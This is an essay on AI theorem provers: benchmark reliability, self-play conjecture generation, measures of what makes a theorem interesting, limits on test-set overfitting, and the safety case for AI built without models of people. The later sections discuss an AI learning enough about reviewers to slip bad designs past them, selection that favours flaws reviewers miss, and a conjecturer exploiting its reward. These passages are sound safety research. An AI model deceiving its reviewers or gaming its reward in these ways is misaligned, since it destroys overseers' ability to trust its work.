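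Faulty statements are a problem here too. *h1* (2026) reports proofs of eight targets from Formal Conjectures, but its developers first had to correct two of the statements. One applied a measurement to a graph instead of its complement, which joins exactly the points that the original graph leaves unjoined.

### How far the results agree

The scores hold up fairly well when the problems are new but of a familiar kind. Formal provers that did well on old contest problems also did well at new olympiads, and strong provers lost only a few points on the altered miniF2F problems. The scores are much less reliable when the form of the problem or the surrounding definitions change. Ineq-Comp found this in school-level inequalities, and SorryDB found it in working Lean projects.

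Aristotle succeeded on the 2025 olympiad problems, but when *LeanMarathon* (2026) tried it on two research papers about Erdős problems, it failed to formalize either after tens of hours. *LeanMarathon*'s own system, built for long formalization projects, completed all seven target theorems, proving 258 lemmas and theorems along the way. The comparison comes from that system's developers, but it fits the results from SorryDB.

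Judging by AutoformBench, newer general models have largely overcome the difficulty with unfamiliar definitions. They have learned from far more human writing than the specialised provers. AutoformBench tested no specialised prover, so its results are not evidence that training aimed at contests now transfers better.

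## Can a prover choose its own problems without human ones?

Even the open problems in these tests came from lists that people had compiled. AlphaGeometry made its own training theorems from random diagrams, but that method works only for geometry. A few more general systems create problems as well as solve them, and adjust the difficulty as they improve. One needs only a set of axioms and no human problems, but it has worked only on a small scale. The stronger ones build on human problems, and the best available experiment suggests that they need them.

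### Starting from axioms

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called Minimo, which is given only the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory. Its language model starts with random weights, so it has no prior training on mathematics or English.

An untrained model would normally produce gibberish. To prevent this, a program lists every continuation the formal language allows at each point in a statement, and the model can choose only from that list. For example, if the axioms introduce zero and a successor function, which takes each number to the next, the list after "the successor of" contains only expressions for numbers, so the model can't continue with an equals sign. Minimo drops any statement that is still unfinished after 150 tokens, but this happens less than 10% of the time.

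A well-formed statement can still be false or trivial. Minimo is designed to generate statements that are hard for its current prover but still provable, and it measures difficulty by how likely the prover was to find the proof. If the prover gives each step a probability of 1/2, a three-step proof has a probability of 1/8 and a six-step proof has a probability of 1/64, so the six-step proof counts as harder. After each round, Minimo labels the 10% of statements with the least likely proofs "hard" and the 50% with the most likely proofs "trivial". The model trains on the labelled statements, so it learns what a hard one looks like. As the prover improves, old proofs become more likely, so the model has to find new statements that are still hard.

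At first the prover fails on 80% to 90% of the conjectures. Minimo also learns from these failures, because a failed search often proves something else. For example, a search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 may arrive at 2 + 1 = 3. Minimo then treats the search as a successful proof of 2 + 1 = 3, and that equation as an example of a true conjecture. Without this relabelling, the conjectures became easy and remained so.

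Poesia and colleagues trained their prover for five rounds of 200 conjectures each, then tested it on human-written theorems that were not in its training data. They used 35 theorems from a logic textbook by Stephen Kleene and 10 levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches beginners to use Lean. The prover solved more of both as training went on, so practice on its own problems helped with human ones. Only the final version proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on the right variable. But the team compared the prover only with its own earlier versions on these theorems, so the test doesn't show that choosing hard problems helped more than choosing others would have. The theorems also had to be provable directly from the axioms, which excludes most of mathematics.

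Minimo's conjectures got harder mostly by getting longer. In group theory, e stands for the identity, which changes nothing when it multiplies another element. An early conjecture was e = e. By the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). Both sides equal e, so the statement is hardly more informative than the early one, although its proof takes nine steps. Poesia and colleagues attribute this to Minimo's fixed library. The system can't save a theorem for later use or define a new concept, so it has few other ways to make a problem harder.

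### Variations on human statements

In *STP* (Self-play Theorem Prover), Dong and Ma (2025) began their Lean experiments with a DeepSeek prover that had already trained on many proofs. They then used Mathlib to teach it to make conjectures. Each example consisted of a lemma and two theorems from the same file whose proofs both use that lemma. Given the lemma and the first theorem, the model learned to produce the second. The model therefore learned what a natural next theorem looks like from the work of the people who wrote Mathlib.

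Its main source of problems is LeanWorkbook, a set of about 89,000 formal statements translated from ordinary language. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The conjecturer receives a statement that the prover has already proved, the proof, and a lemma from the proof. It writes a related conjecture.
2. The prover makes 32 attempts at each conjecture and at each statement it has not yet proved.
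3. The prover trains on its correct proofs, except those of easy problems.
4. The conjecturer trains on the conjectures that pass a series of filters.

The filters keep a conjecture only if the prover proved it in at least one attempt but no more than a quarter of them. The proof must also use the lemma from step 1, which keeps the conjecture related to the original statement. An "elegancy" filter then removes the 20% of remaining conjectures with the shortest proofs relative to their own length. Finally, STP weights the rest so that their mix of topics resembles that of the unproved human statements.

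One original statement was that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² when x is between 0 and 1. STP reasonably generalised this to 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1. Another was that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1. STP turned this into the conjecture that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1, which is true but odd, because the remainder is always 0. Dong and Ma thought this conjecture was unlikely to appear in any dataset.

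STP proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, compared with about 13% for the previous best result from expert iteration. That earlier result came from another team's prover, so self-play doesn't explain the whole gain. Dong and Ma therefore offer a closer comparison: they ran expert iteration from the same starting models with the same number of proof attempts, and STP still improved faster.

An experiment in Isabelle, another proof assistant, makes the reason fairly clear. At one point in training, the prover made 2.5 million attempts at the human statements it had not yet proved, and only 131 succeeded, which left almost no new proofs for expert iteration. But the prover could prove at least 47% of STP's conjectures, so it always had new proofs to train on.

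The benefit extended to other problems. With 3,200 attempts per problem, STP solved 65.0% of the problems in miniF2F's test half, compared with 54.9% for DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning version of the same starting model. STP had used miniF2F's validation half as training problems. A run half as long that left those problems out of self-play solved 61.1%, although the starting model had already trained on them.

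### Adding a judge of quality

STP's filters did not eliminate pointless conjectures. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that in long runs a conjecturer learns to exploit its reward by producing artificially complicated statements. Their system, SGS, is probably the strongest self-play prover published in 2026. It overtook STP after about a million proof attempts in a direct comparison.

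SGS aims to solve a fixed set of 3,323 target problems. These are Lean translations, mostly of human problems from primary school to undergraduate level. For each unsolved target, the conjecturer writes a simpler related problem, and the prover makes eight attempts at it. The conjecturer gets no reward if every attempt fails or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in the round. Otherwise, its reward is higher when fewer attempts succeed. SGS then multiplies this reward by a score from a third model, the Guide, which judges whether the new problem is relevant to the target and cleanly stated.

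After 200 rounds, SGS with 7 billion parameters had solved more of the targets than DeepSeek's prover with 671 billion parameters solved in four attempts. But SGS had made about 1,600 attempts at each target while training on them, so this result doesn't show which would do better on new problems. A better comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets, without conjectures. Bailey and colleagues estimate from the training curves that SGS would eventually solve 7% more targets than that method.

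They also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the Guide, over 80% of the conjectures came to have conclusions of the form "this or that or that", compared with under 10% of the targets, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The prover could solve more of these conjectures than of SGS's normal ones, but it learned less from them. The estimated share of targets it would eventually solve fell from 67.1% to 65.5%, a small drop given that the estimates can vary by about 1.1%.

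Removing the targets mattered much more. Without unsolved human problems to target, and without the Guide, the conjecturer still produced many hard problems. But these didn't help the prover solve the targets, and it did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The version that kept the targets and lost only the Guide did much better. This comparison is the clearest evidence that self-play depends on human problems, although the researchers measured success only on those same problems. The untargeted conjectures may have improved the prover at other mathematics that the test could not detect.

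The Guide also relies on human judgment. It is a language model following written instructions, which the team developed over a long trial run. They read the generated problems, noted their flaws, and told the Guide to give problems with those flaws lower scores. SGS needs no human to rate each conjecture because the instructions already reflect the team's preferences.

### Inequalities in the olympiad style

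*Proving Olympiad Algebraic Inequalities without Human Demonstrations* (Wei, Sun and Wang, 2024) describes AIPS, a system for inequalities in three or four variables that generates problems without a language model. It starts with random expressions that stay the same when the variables rotate, such as a/b + b/c + c/a, and applies known theorems to them. The AM-GM inequality, for instance, shows that this expression is at least 3 for positive numbers, because the three fractions multiply to 1. In eight hours on 32 processors, AIPS generated 191,643 inequalities.

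To prove a given inequality, AIPS applies the same theorems to either side to get new inequalities, any one of which would imply the original. A neural network estimates which one will be easiest to prove, and AIPS works on that next. The network first learned to estimate difficulty from how deeply nested the expressions were. It then trained on a curriculum of 1,000 inequalities, ordered from simple to complex, and adjusted its estimates according to which steps had led to a proof.

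The 1,000 problems came from AIPS's own collection and no person wrote a proof for the system to copy, so "without human demonstrations" is accurate. But people decided what kind of problem it would practise on. They supplied six named inequalities popular in olympiads and dozens of rules for rearranging expressions. They chose symmetric expressions because contest setters value concise and elegant problems. AIPS also discards any inequality whose two sides can never be equal, such as a/b + b/c + c/a ≥ 2, which is true but weaker than it could be. A similar test would have rejected STP's remark about remainders.

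The final test used 20 human problems from the IMO, its shortlists and national olympiads, with a limit of 90 minutes per problem. AIPS solved 10. Before training on the curriculum it solved 7, as did a simple rule that always tried the least nested inequality. Three extra problems out of 20 could easily be luck, but AIPS also needed far fewer steps as training continued, which makes a real improvement more likely.

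Two gold medallists and one silver medallist from a national olympiad also rated ten of the generated problems for difficulty and elegance, and a major city used one in its 2024 olympiad. AIPS can evidently produce problems that contest setters want. But ten problems chosen for their long proofs give little idea of how many of the other 191,633 are good.

### True statements that nobody needs

A program can easily generate true statements forever, proving that 1 + 1 = 2, then that 2 + 1 = 3, and so on, but finding interesting ones is harder. The automated-reasoning researcher Larry Wos included this difficulty in a list of open problems for the field. In Problem 31, as quoted in *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry* (2024), he asks what properties would let a program find "new and interesting theorems" instead of proving ones that people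 propose.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, show mathematically why increasing the number of theorems a prover can prove is a poor goal on its own. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two theorems if any prover of a given type would succeed on both about equally often. A conjecturer moves at random along the links, and the prover trains on the theorems it reaches. Suppose that at least a fixed share of the links from any finite group of theorems lead outside the group. Under this and some further assumptions about how provers learn, the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially, but they could all be increasingly complicated sums.

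Chen and Li therefore propose that the prover instead maximise the number of theorems within a few links of one it can already prove. Suppose two provers can each prove six theorems. One prover's six are close together and have mostly the same neighbours, while the other's are spread over two separate regions. The second prover scores higher. This goal would discourage endless sums, but a theorem can be far from all the others and still interest no one.

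### Can a formula measure interest?

Researchers have proposed many measures of how interesting a theorem is. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) tested several of them against mathematicians' choices in Mathlib, whose contributors list the main results of each file, link some theorems from curated lists such as "100 theorems", and call others by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem. The table shows how often each measure ranks a theorem that people singled out above one they didn't, within the same area of mathematics. Guessing would score 50%.

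| Measure | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in later proofs | 58.1% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| Length of proof relative to statement | 68.5% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| Length of the chain of earlier results behind it | 72.5% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| Language model reading the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| All features known once the theorem has a proof | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
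| Those features plus the language model | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

The measure that relies least on human judgment is difficulty for the current prover, which Minimo, STP and SGS all use. Minimo can calculate it without any human data. People still choose the cut-offs, such as STP's success rate of a quarter, but these don't reflect which mathematics matters. Difficulty alone is therefore not enough, since a statement can be hard for a prover simply because it is long and messy.

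Measuring a theorem's usefulness in later proofs still relies on human judgment in Mathlib, because it counts how often people chose to build on the theorem. A machine could avoid this by counting uses in its own library, but a lemma might then score highly by helping to prove many pointless theorems. Usefulness is also a weak guide to which theorems mathematicians single out. Adding it to the features already known when a theorem was proved changed Gangloff's scores by at most 0.3 percentage points. It did better for definitions, scoring 67.7%, compared with 60.9% for the other features and 54.9% for the language model. But a new definition has no uses yet, so a system would have to keep it for a while before judging its value.

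A short statement with a long proof often seems deep, and STP's elegancy filter relies on this idea. The formula uses only the lengths of the statement and the proof, but human judgment affects both. "17 is prime" is short because someone thought primes important enough to define; without that definition, the statement would have to spell out which numbers don't divide 17. Anyone who measures lengths in Mathlib's language therefore inherits its contributors' views about which concepts deserve a name. The measure can also badly overrate a theorem. *Compression is all you need* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. Some enormous values of k have very short descriptions, so the statement can be tiny, but its proof may be huge without being especially interesting.

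Novelty can depend on human work in the same way. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) counts a conjecture as new if a Lean command can't prove it directly from a theorem in Mathlib or from the system's own earlier output. The test is automatic, but it relies on comparison with what people have already put in the library, and a slightly altered version of a known theorem can pass.

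A language-model judge, like the Guide in SGS, relies on human judgment because it has learned from human writing which results people consider important. Gangloff uses human judgment more directly, by fitting the weights of the features to people's choices. A single set of weights kept at least 91% of the predictive power of weights fitted separately to each of the three kinds of choice. Mathematicians evidently agree on much of what makes a theorem interesting, and a formula can capture part of it by learning from their choices.

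Even this formula may not help much with the choice a conjecturer faces most often, between close variants of the same theorem. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of 1,467 theorems that people had singled out, for example by weakening them or taking special cases. The features that didn't depend on the surrounding text ranked the original above all its variants in only 33% of cases, compared with 21% for random guessing. They also did little better than chance on any kind of variant missing from their training examples.

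## How much information passes when people choose systems by test score?

Even if a prover invented all its own problems, its developers would build several versions and probably keep the one with the best test score. That choice passes on some information about the test problems, and so about what the people who set them value. There is an upper limit on how much information it can pass on and on how much it can inflate the winner's score.

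### Counting the bits

One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Ana had eight versions of Parity, and a colleague could find out which one she kept by asking three yes-or-no questions, each halving the remaining list. In general, a choice among k candidates conveys at most log₂ k bits. Doubling the number of candidates adds only one bit, so the limit is about 10 bits for a thousand versions and about 20 for a million.

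The figure is a maximum because some choices are predictable. If seven of the versions barely work, anyone can guess which one Ana will keep, and her choice reveals almost nothing about the contest problems.

### How far luck can raise the winning score

Suppose a team compares k provers on n problems drawn independently from a large supply, and these problems had no influence on how the team built the provers. Prover i solves a share sᵢ of these problems and would solve a share pᵢ of the whole supply. The difference dᵢ = sᵢ − pᵢ is its luck, the amount by which its score overstates its ability. The winner's luck is at most D, the largest of the k differences, so a limit on E[D], the average of D over all possible samples, also limits the winner's average luck.

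Each result is either 0 or 1. For the average of n such results, a standard theorem called Hoeffding's lemma gives E[exp(λdᵢ)] ≤ exp(λ²/(8n)) for any positive number λ. The largest of the k terms exp(λdᵢ) can't exceed their sum, so

E[exp(λD)] ≤ k exp(λ²/(8n)).

Because the exponential function curves upwards, exp(λE[D]) is at most E[exp(λD)]. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

E[D] ≤ (ln k)/λ + λ/(8n).

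The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(8n ln k), and then

E[D] ≤ √(2 ln k) / (2√n).

For Ana's eight versions and 20 problems, the limit is 23 percentage points, or 4.6 problems. In the earlier example, where every version had an even chance of solving each problem, the best of the eight solved about three more problems than expected, through luck.

The limit depends much more on the number of problems than on the number of candidates. Squaring the number of candidates raises the limit by only 41%, while cutting the number of problems to a quarter doubles it.

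In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2015) proved a more general limit, σ√(2I/n). σ measures how much a single result can vary, and is 1/2 for problems that a prover either solves or doesn't. I is the mutual information between the choice and the candidates' luck, or how much knowing one reveals about the other. A choice among k candidates carries at most ln k nats of information (one bit is about 0.69 nats), and replacing I with ln k gives the formula above. When I is b bits, the limit is about 0.59√(b/n).

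This version is useful because I is often much smaller than ln k. If one prover is so much better than the others that it would win on almost any sample, the choice hardly depends on luck, and selecting it barely inflates its score.

### Two examples

To choose search settings for AlphaGeometry2, Chervonyi and colleagues tried six beam sizes, five depths and six numbers of suggestions, changing one at a time. All three series include the starting combination, so there were 15 distinct combinations. Choosing the best of them conveys at most 3.9 bits about the test problems. With 50 problems, this can inflate the winner's score by at most 16 percentage points on average, or about eight problems. The winning combination solved 38, so in the worst case it might solve only about 30 of 50 similar new problems.

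The 50 formal problems come from 45 contest problems, so they are not quite an independent sample. Using 45 in the formula raises the limit to 17 points.

For the second example, suppose a team compares 100 versions of a prover on the 244 test problems of miniF2F and reports the best score. The choice conveys at most 6.6 bits, and the limit is about 10 points, or 24 problems. For a prover that really solves 90% of such problems, the limit falls to about 6 points, because results vary less when most are successes. That is still more than three times the gap between the two leading provers with 32 attempts per problem. The team would need about 23,000 problems to bring the general limit for 100 versions down to one point.

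None of this applies to a team that chooses its version on the validation half and then runs it once on the test half.

### Why the real effect is usually smaller

The limit covers the case where candidates' luck is unrelated, but versions of one system tend to solve the same problems. If a sample happens to be easy, all their scores rise together, and choosing the highest adds little to that rise. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured this overlap among 66 image classifiers tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes had been independent.

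Provers can be even more alike. The four that Leang and colleagues compared on miniF2F had the same result on 225 of the 244 problems, so choosing among them could affect the score only on the other 19. The limit on this effect is 13 problems for four unrelated provers, but fewer than four for these provers if we treat the 19 problems as the whole sample.

The same reasoning applies to AlphaGeometry2's settings. Its formal language could not express six of the 50 problems, and its engine solved 16 without the language model, so the settings could affect the result on at most 28. Some settings also had no real chance of being chosen, since the scores ranged from about 19 to 38.

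Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five tasks and compared choosing the best of 30 random settings by validation score with choosing it by test score. Choosing by test score raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images, and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a much smaller set of sentence pairs. On CIFAR-10, both methods picked the same settings in almost half the runs. The ranking of the models hardly changed on any task.

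Random search is a mild test of overfitting, however. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that a person who studies each result before choosing the next setting could overfit more.

For much of the 2010s, image researchers chose designs by their scores on the same few test sets, and some worried that the reported progress was partly an illusion. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) checked this with new test sets built by the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet. But the models stayed in almost the same order, and each point gained on an old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one.

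The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that the newest models did best on the new test images, even though their designers had the most time to adapt to the old ones. If the designers had mainly been fitting the old images, these models should have lost the most accuracy. Accuracy also fell by a similar amount for models older than ImageNet, so the new images were probably just harder. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in over a hundred contests on the website Kaggle and likewise found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

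These results are reassuring about reusing test sets in general, but less so about provers, because the image test sets were far larger. ImageNet researchers usually test on 50,000 images. For the same number of candidates, the limit is 14 times as high on miniF2F's 244 test problems and 32 times as high on AlphaGeometry2's 50.

### Using the same problems again and again

Teams usually make more than one choice. Ten successive choices among 15 settings can convey 39 bits, which makes the limit 52 points on 50 problems. Developers also usually learn more than which candidate won. An exact score on 244 problems has 245 possible values, so it can convey up to 7.9 bits, and a list of the solved problems can convey up to 244 bits.

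When each new candidate depends on earlier scores, the overstatement can grow as fast as √(k/n), instead of with the logarithm of k. Suppose two provers each solve 60% of problems, but not the same ones. A team could write many small programs that each send every problem to one prover or the other at random. It could then keep the programs that scored above average on the test and combine them into one that sends each problem to the prover most of them chose. The combined program would score above 60% on the test but still solve only about 60% of new problems, because its choices would reflect only which prover happened to solve each test problem.

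Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a remedy called the reusable holdout. A prover team could develop on the validation half and access the test half only through a program. When the team submits a new version, the program compares its scores on the two halves. If the scores are close, the program reports only that. If not, it returns the test score with random noise added. The team can check a very large number of versions this way, as long as only a limited number of them overfit.

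*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for public leaderboards. The leaderboard publishes a new rounded score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a fixed step, and otherwise repeats the old one. With five-point steps, the published score can improve only about 20 times, however many versions the entrant submits, so submitting the random programs above would reveal very little. The possible error grows only with the cube root of log(k)/n, up to a small correction.

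This guarantee needs a large test set. For 100 submissions and 244 problems, Blum and Hardt's formula allows an error of more than 50 points whatever the step. A team with so few problems might do better to split them many times, choose a version on one part and score it on the other each time, and average the scores. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a method of this kind for language models.

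Blum and Hardt also suggested that researchers unintentionally follow something like the Ladder, since they mostly respond to clear improvements on the best published result. This may help explain why the image benchmarks lasted so well. But Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, showed that the protection weakens when a benchmark reports several scores, because a system can then be the best in many ways.

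Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting up to 32,768 random programs like those above. When a benchmark published only new records for the overall score, the attacker ranked first on the reused questions, but not on held-back ones, in 49% of trials. When it published every set of task scores that no earlier submission had beaten on every task, the figure rose to 95%. The attack was deliberate, and they leave open how often ordinary development comes close to it.

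The problem is harder to control across a whole field. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts, and each team that uses miniF2F is in effect another account. Teams also copy each other's methods, which carry over whatever earlier teams learned from the test problems. For provers, the closest equivalent to the image replications is Leang and colleagues' altered version of miniF2F. Strong provers lost only three to five points on it, so years of reuse have probably not distorted the scores badly.

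### Changes that are not on a list

The bit count works for search settings because the team could have listed all 15 combinations before looking at any problems. It fails for a new predicate or deduction rule that someone writes after reading the unsolved problems, because the candidates include anything a person could think of.

In an extreme case, a developer could add a rule for each unsolved problem, stating that the required conclusion holds in any diagram with that problem's premises. Each rule would be true and would raise the score by one. The system would then score 100% but be hardly any better at geometry.

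In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) proposed a way to measure changes of this kind. They imagined an expert who fell asleep when the test set was created and had just woken up, and counted the bits needed to tell this expert how to reproduce a design. English takes about one bit per character, so they could describe ResNet-152, an influential image classifier, in 426 to 1,032 bits, depending on how they counted and how much the expert already knew. With 50,000 test images, even the longest description gave a useful guarantee that the error rate was at most 9.5%, against a measured 4.5%. With 244 problems, a 426-bit description would allow the measured score to be as much as 78 percentage points too high.

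One of AlphaGeometry2's changes was to "allow linear equations of angles, ratios and distances". That phrase has 54 characters, so at about one bit per character it takes about 54 bits, compared with fewer than four for the choice of search settings. On 50 problems, the limit for 54 bits is 61 points, which is too high to be useful.

The actual inflation is probably far smaller, because the change also helps with many problems outside those 50. Russo and Zou's formula measures only information about luck, which would not carry over to a fresh sample. A preference for sums of angles remains useful on new olympiads, which also involve them. Developers can therefore pass much human taste to a prover without inflating its score.

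Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found a practical way to tell the two kinds of information apart. They had an AI agent improve models by trial and error, then gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the strategy in at most 32 tokens. The second agent roughly matched the first in 38 of 41 cases. Next, they gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. Of the 102 resulting models, 38 did much worse on held-back data. Even 128-token descriptions could not reproduce the scores of any of those 38, although the test also wrongly flagged six of the other 64. A rule written for one olympiad problem would probably fail such a test, while the idea of adding angles would probably pass.

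### A million problems

AlphaProof's developers gave it much more information through practice problems. If a typical problem is 200 characters long, the million problems they translated contain about 200 million bits at Arora and Zhang's rate.

| What people pass on | Most it can convey |
|---|---|
| Whether a new version beats the old one | 1 bit |
| The best of 15 search settings | 3.9 bits |
| The best of 100 versions | 6.6 bits |
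| An exact score on 244 problems | 7.9 bits |
| The phrase about linear equations | About 54 bits |
| Which of 244 problems a prover solved | 244 bits |
| A million problems of 200 characters | About 200 million bits |

The last figure is a rough upper limit. Many contest problems resemble each other, which lowers the true total, and a prover may not retain everything in its training data. But even if 99.9% of the content were repeated or lost, 200,000 bits would remain, about 50,000 times as much as the choice of search settings could convey. Translating each problem about 80 times does not multiply the total, because the extra versions add only random variation and whatever the translating model had learned from other human text.

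AlphaGeometry had no such problems to learn from. If its formal language, rules and construction actions took 20,000 characters to write down, they would contain about 20,000 bits at the same rate of about one bit per character. That is one ten-thousandth of the information in AlphaProof's practice problems.

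## Does this guidance undermine the safety case for AI without models of people?

The safety case for building powerful AI without a human model depends more on what a prover learns from people than on how many bits it receives. Thousands of bits about triangles would not help it deceive anyone, but a few facts about what its reviewers tend to overlook might.

### The case against human models

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant set out the main argument for AI without models of people in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Much safety research assumes that an AI will learn what people want from what they say, do or approve of. But approval is a stand-in for what people would want if they had more information and more time to think. A system that learns to predict approval could earn it without giving people what they want.

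Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of an AI that designs a public transport system for a new city, and whose designs look sensible when tested on invented cities. They would trust these designs more if the AI had no human model, because it would then have more information about what makes a design good than about what makes one look good.

Suppose 100 of the AI's 1,000 designs are good, and reviewers approve all of these and 5% of the bad ones. They approve 145 designs, of which 69% are good. Now suppose the AI has learned enough about the reviewers to get half of its bad designs past them. They approve 550 designs, of which only 18% are good. The reviewers are as careful as before, but their approval is now poor evidence of quality. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as losing an independent audit.

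Mistakes might also do less damage in a system without a human model. If a programmer accidentally reversed the sign of the system's goal, a puzzle solver would merely avoid solving puzzles, whereas an AI built to satisfy human preferences would try to frustrate them. A small error could also turn an accurate model of people into a means of manipulating them. Kumar and Garrabrant mention more speculative risks as well. For example, a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

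Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, described one such plan, STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to make sure it wasn't reasoning about anything else. Hubinger expected such a model to be much less able to trick people than one with a detailed understanding of human behaviour.

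### What the proposal would cost

Hubinger did not think restricting the training problems would be enough. A sufficiently capable STEM AI would probably still come into conflict with people, because some aims, such as gaining resources, are useful for almost any goal. It could also build another AI that models people, even if it never did so itself. Developers would still have to detect or prevent this, though Hubinger hoped the lack of a human model would make that easier.

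It's also unclear how people would use such an AI. Kumar and Garrabrant give theorem proving as an example of a task that might not require a human model, and ask how anyone would use a solution to improve the future. They concede that modelling people may be the best way to get good performance on many tasks. That approach now largely prevails in mathematics, where many of the strongest systems are general language models that learned from human text.

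Hubinger's most serious concern was that a STEM AI couldn't help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. Alignment work requires modeling people, which a STEM AI must avoid to stay safe. It might therefore speed up the development of powerful AI without making that AI safer.

Readers on the forum LessWrong argued about this in 2022, when OpenAI published its prover trained by expert iteration. In the comments on *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems*, one reader called the research very harmful and asked OpenAI to stop. Another replied that it was among the best work on AI capabilities from an alignment perspective, and cited STEM AI and the post by Kumar and Garrabrant. A third hoped that a prover would produce the mathematics needed to solve alignment. The objection to this hope was that the hard part of alignment is finding the right definitions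 and statements, which a proof assistant doesn't supply.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) argues that designing AI that people can understand and steer will require new mathematics, so a system limited to mathematics could still be useful. But someone would have to decide which theorems matter for safety, and people are much better able to do that than a prover with no model of people.

### Human influence that the proposal already allowed for

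Kumar and Garrabrant noted that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them, and they did not claim that leaving out a human model would remove human influence. Their point applies directly to Olympiad problems, which people design for other people.

Kumar and Garrabrant also describe what happens when developers test a system, reject it because of a flaw, change it and test again. Over many versions, this favours systems whose flaws the reviewers don't notice. They call this outer-loop optimisation, because the pressure comes from outside the training process. They consider it less worrying than training a system directly on a model of human approval, partly because it acts less often.

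A team can only select from the versions it has built. Suppose each version has a one in a thousand chance of having a flaw that reviewers would mistake for a strength. If the team builds eight versions, there is less than a 1% chance that any of them has the flaw, compared with about 63% if it builds a thousand. The danger grows further if each new version starts from the previous winner, because small advantages in pleasing the reviewers can then accumulate.

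Human choices can shape a prover without giving it human taste in mathematics, and a prover can have human taste without representing human minds. A pocket calculator uses ten digits, probably because people have ten fingers, but no part of it represents a person. Human choices shaped the provers, from AlphaGeometry2's predicates to AlphaProof's million practice problems, but we would need separate evidence to conclude that the provers also absorbed human taste or a model of people.

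### Does AlphaGeometry have human taste?

Most of AlphaGeometry's synthetic theorems lack the symmetry that people like because, according to Trinh and colleagues, the random generator has no aesthetic standard. The language model therefore learned mainly from theorems that few mathematicians would have bothered to state. This is good evidence about the training data but weaker evidence about the trained model, which might still suggest adding the same point a person would when given a symmetrical olympiad problem.

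Proof lengths also suggest that what makes a problem hard for AlphaGeometry differs from what makes it hard for people, since the lengths hardly correlated with contestants' scores on the easier problems (−0.06). But the match on the three hardest problems means that the two kinds of difficulty are at least partly related.

Proof length is at best an indirect measure of taste. The symbolic engine produces most of each proof in very small steps, several of which a person might cover in one line. The correlation therefore probably reflects the engine's rules more than anything the language model learned. Trinh and colleagues observe that AlphaGeometry works with much lower-level tools than people do, which makes its proofs harder to read.

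AlphaGeometry's generator does, however, build its diagrams from a human-made list of constructions that geometers find worth studying, such as centroids and excentres. The system seems to reflect some human judgment about which objects are interesting, but little about which theorems are.

TongGeometry shows that developers can give a system much more of that taste if they try. Zhang and colleagues guided its search with olympiad problems and also wrote rubrics to judge the quality of the problems it proposed. One of these problems appeared in the Beijing round of China's 2024 National High School Mathematics League, and two others made the shortlist for the 2024 US Ersatz Math Olympiad. These three are a tiny selection from billions of theorems, but they show that TongGeometry can produce some problems that contest organisers like.

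TongGeometry doesn't need a model of the competition organisers, because a program can check a diagram for symmetry without representing anyone's reasons for liking symmetry.

A system can also know a lot about people without doing mathematics as they do. In *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* (2025), Epoch AI found that xAI's language model Grok 4 favoured low-level calculation, lacked spatial intuition and, like other language models, did not reason in a particularly human way. Yet Grok 4 learned from human writing and can hold a conversation. AlphaGeometry's odd proofs and AlphaProof's strange Lean code are therefore no evidence that those systems lack a model of people. Their training data is better evidence of whether they have one.

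### What could a prover learn about people?

The researcher known as davidad proposed a useful test in *Side-channels*. An AI can't learn particular facts about human psychology if its training data would be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like minds had built it. The test also requires the AI to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no clock, network connection or source of randomness.

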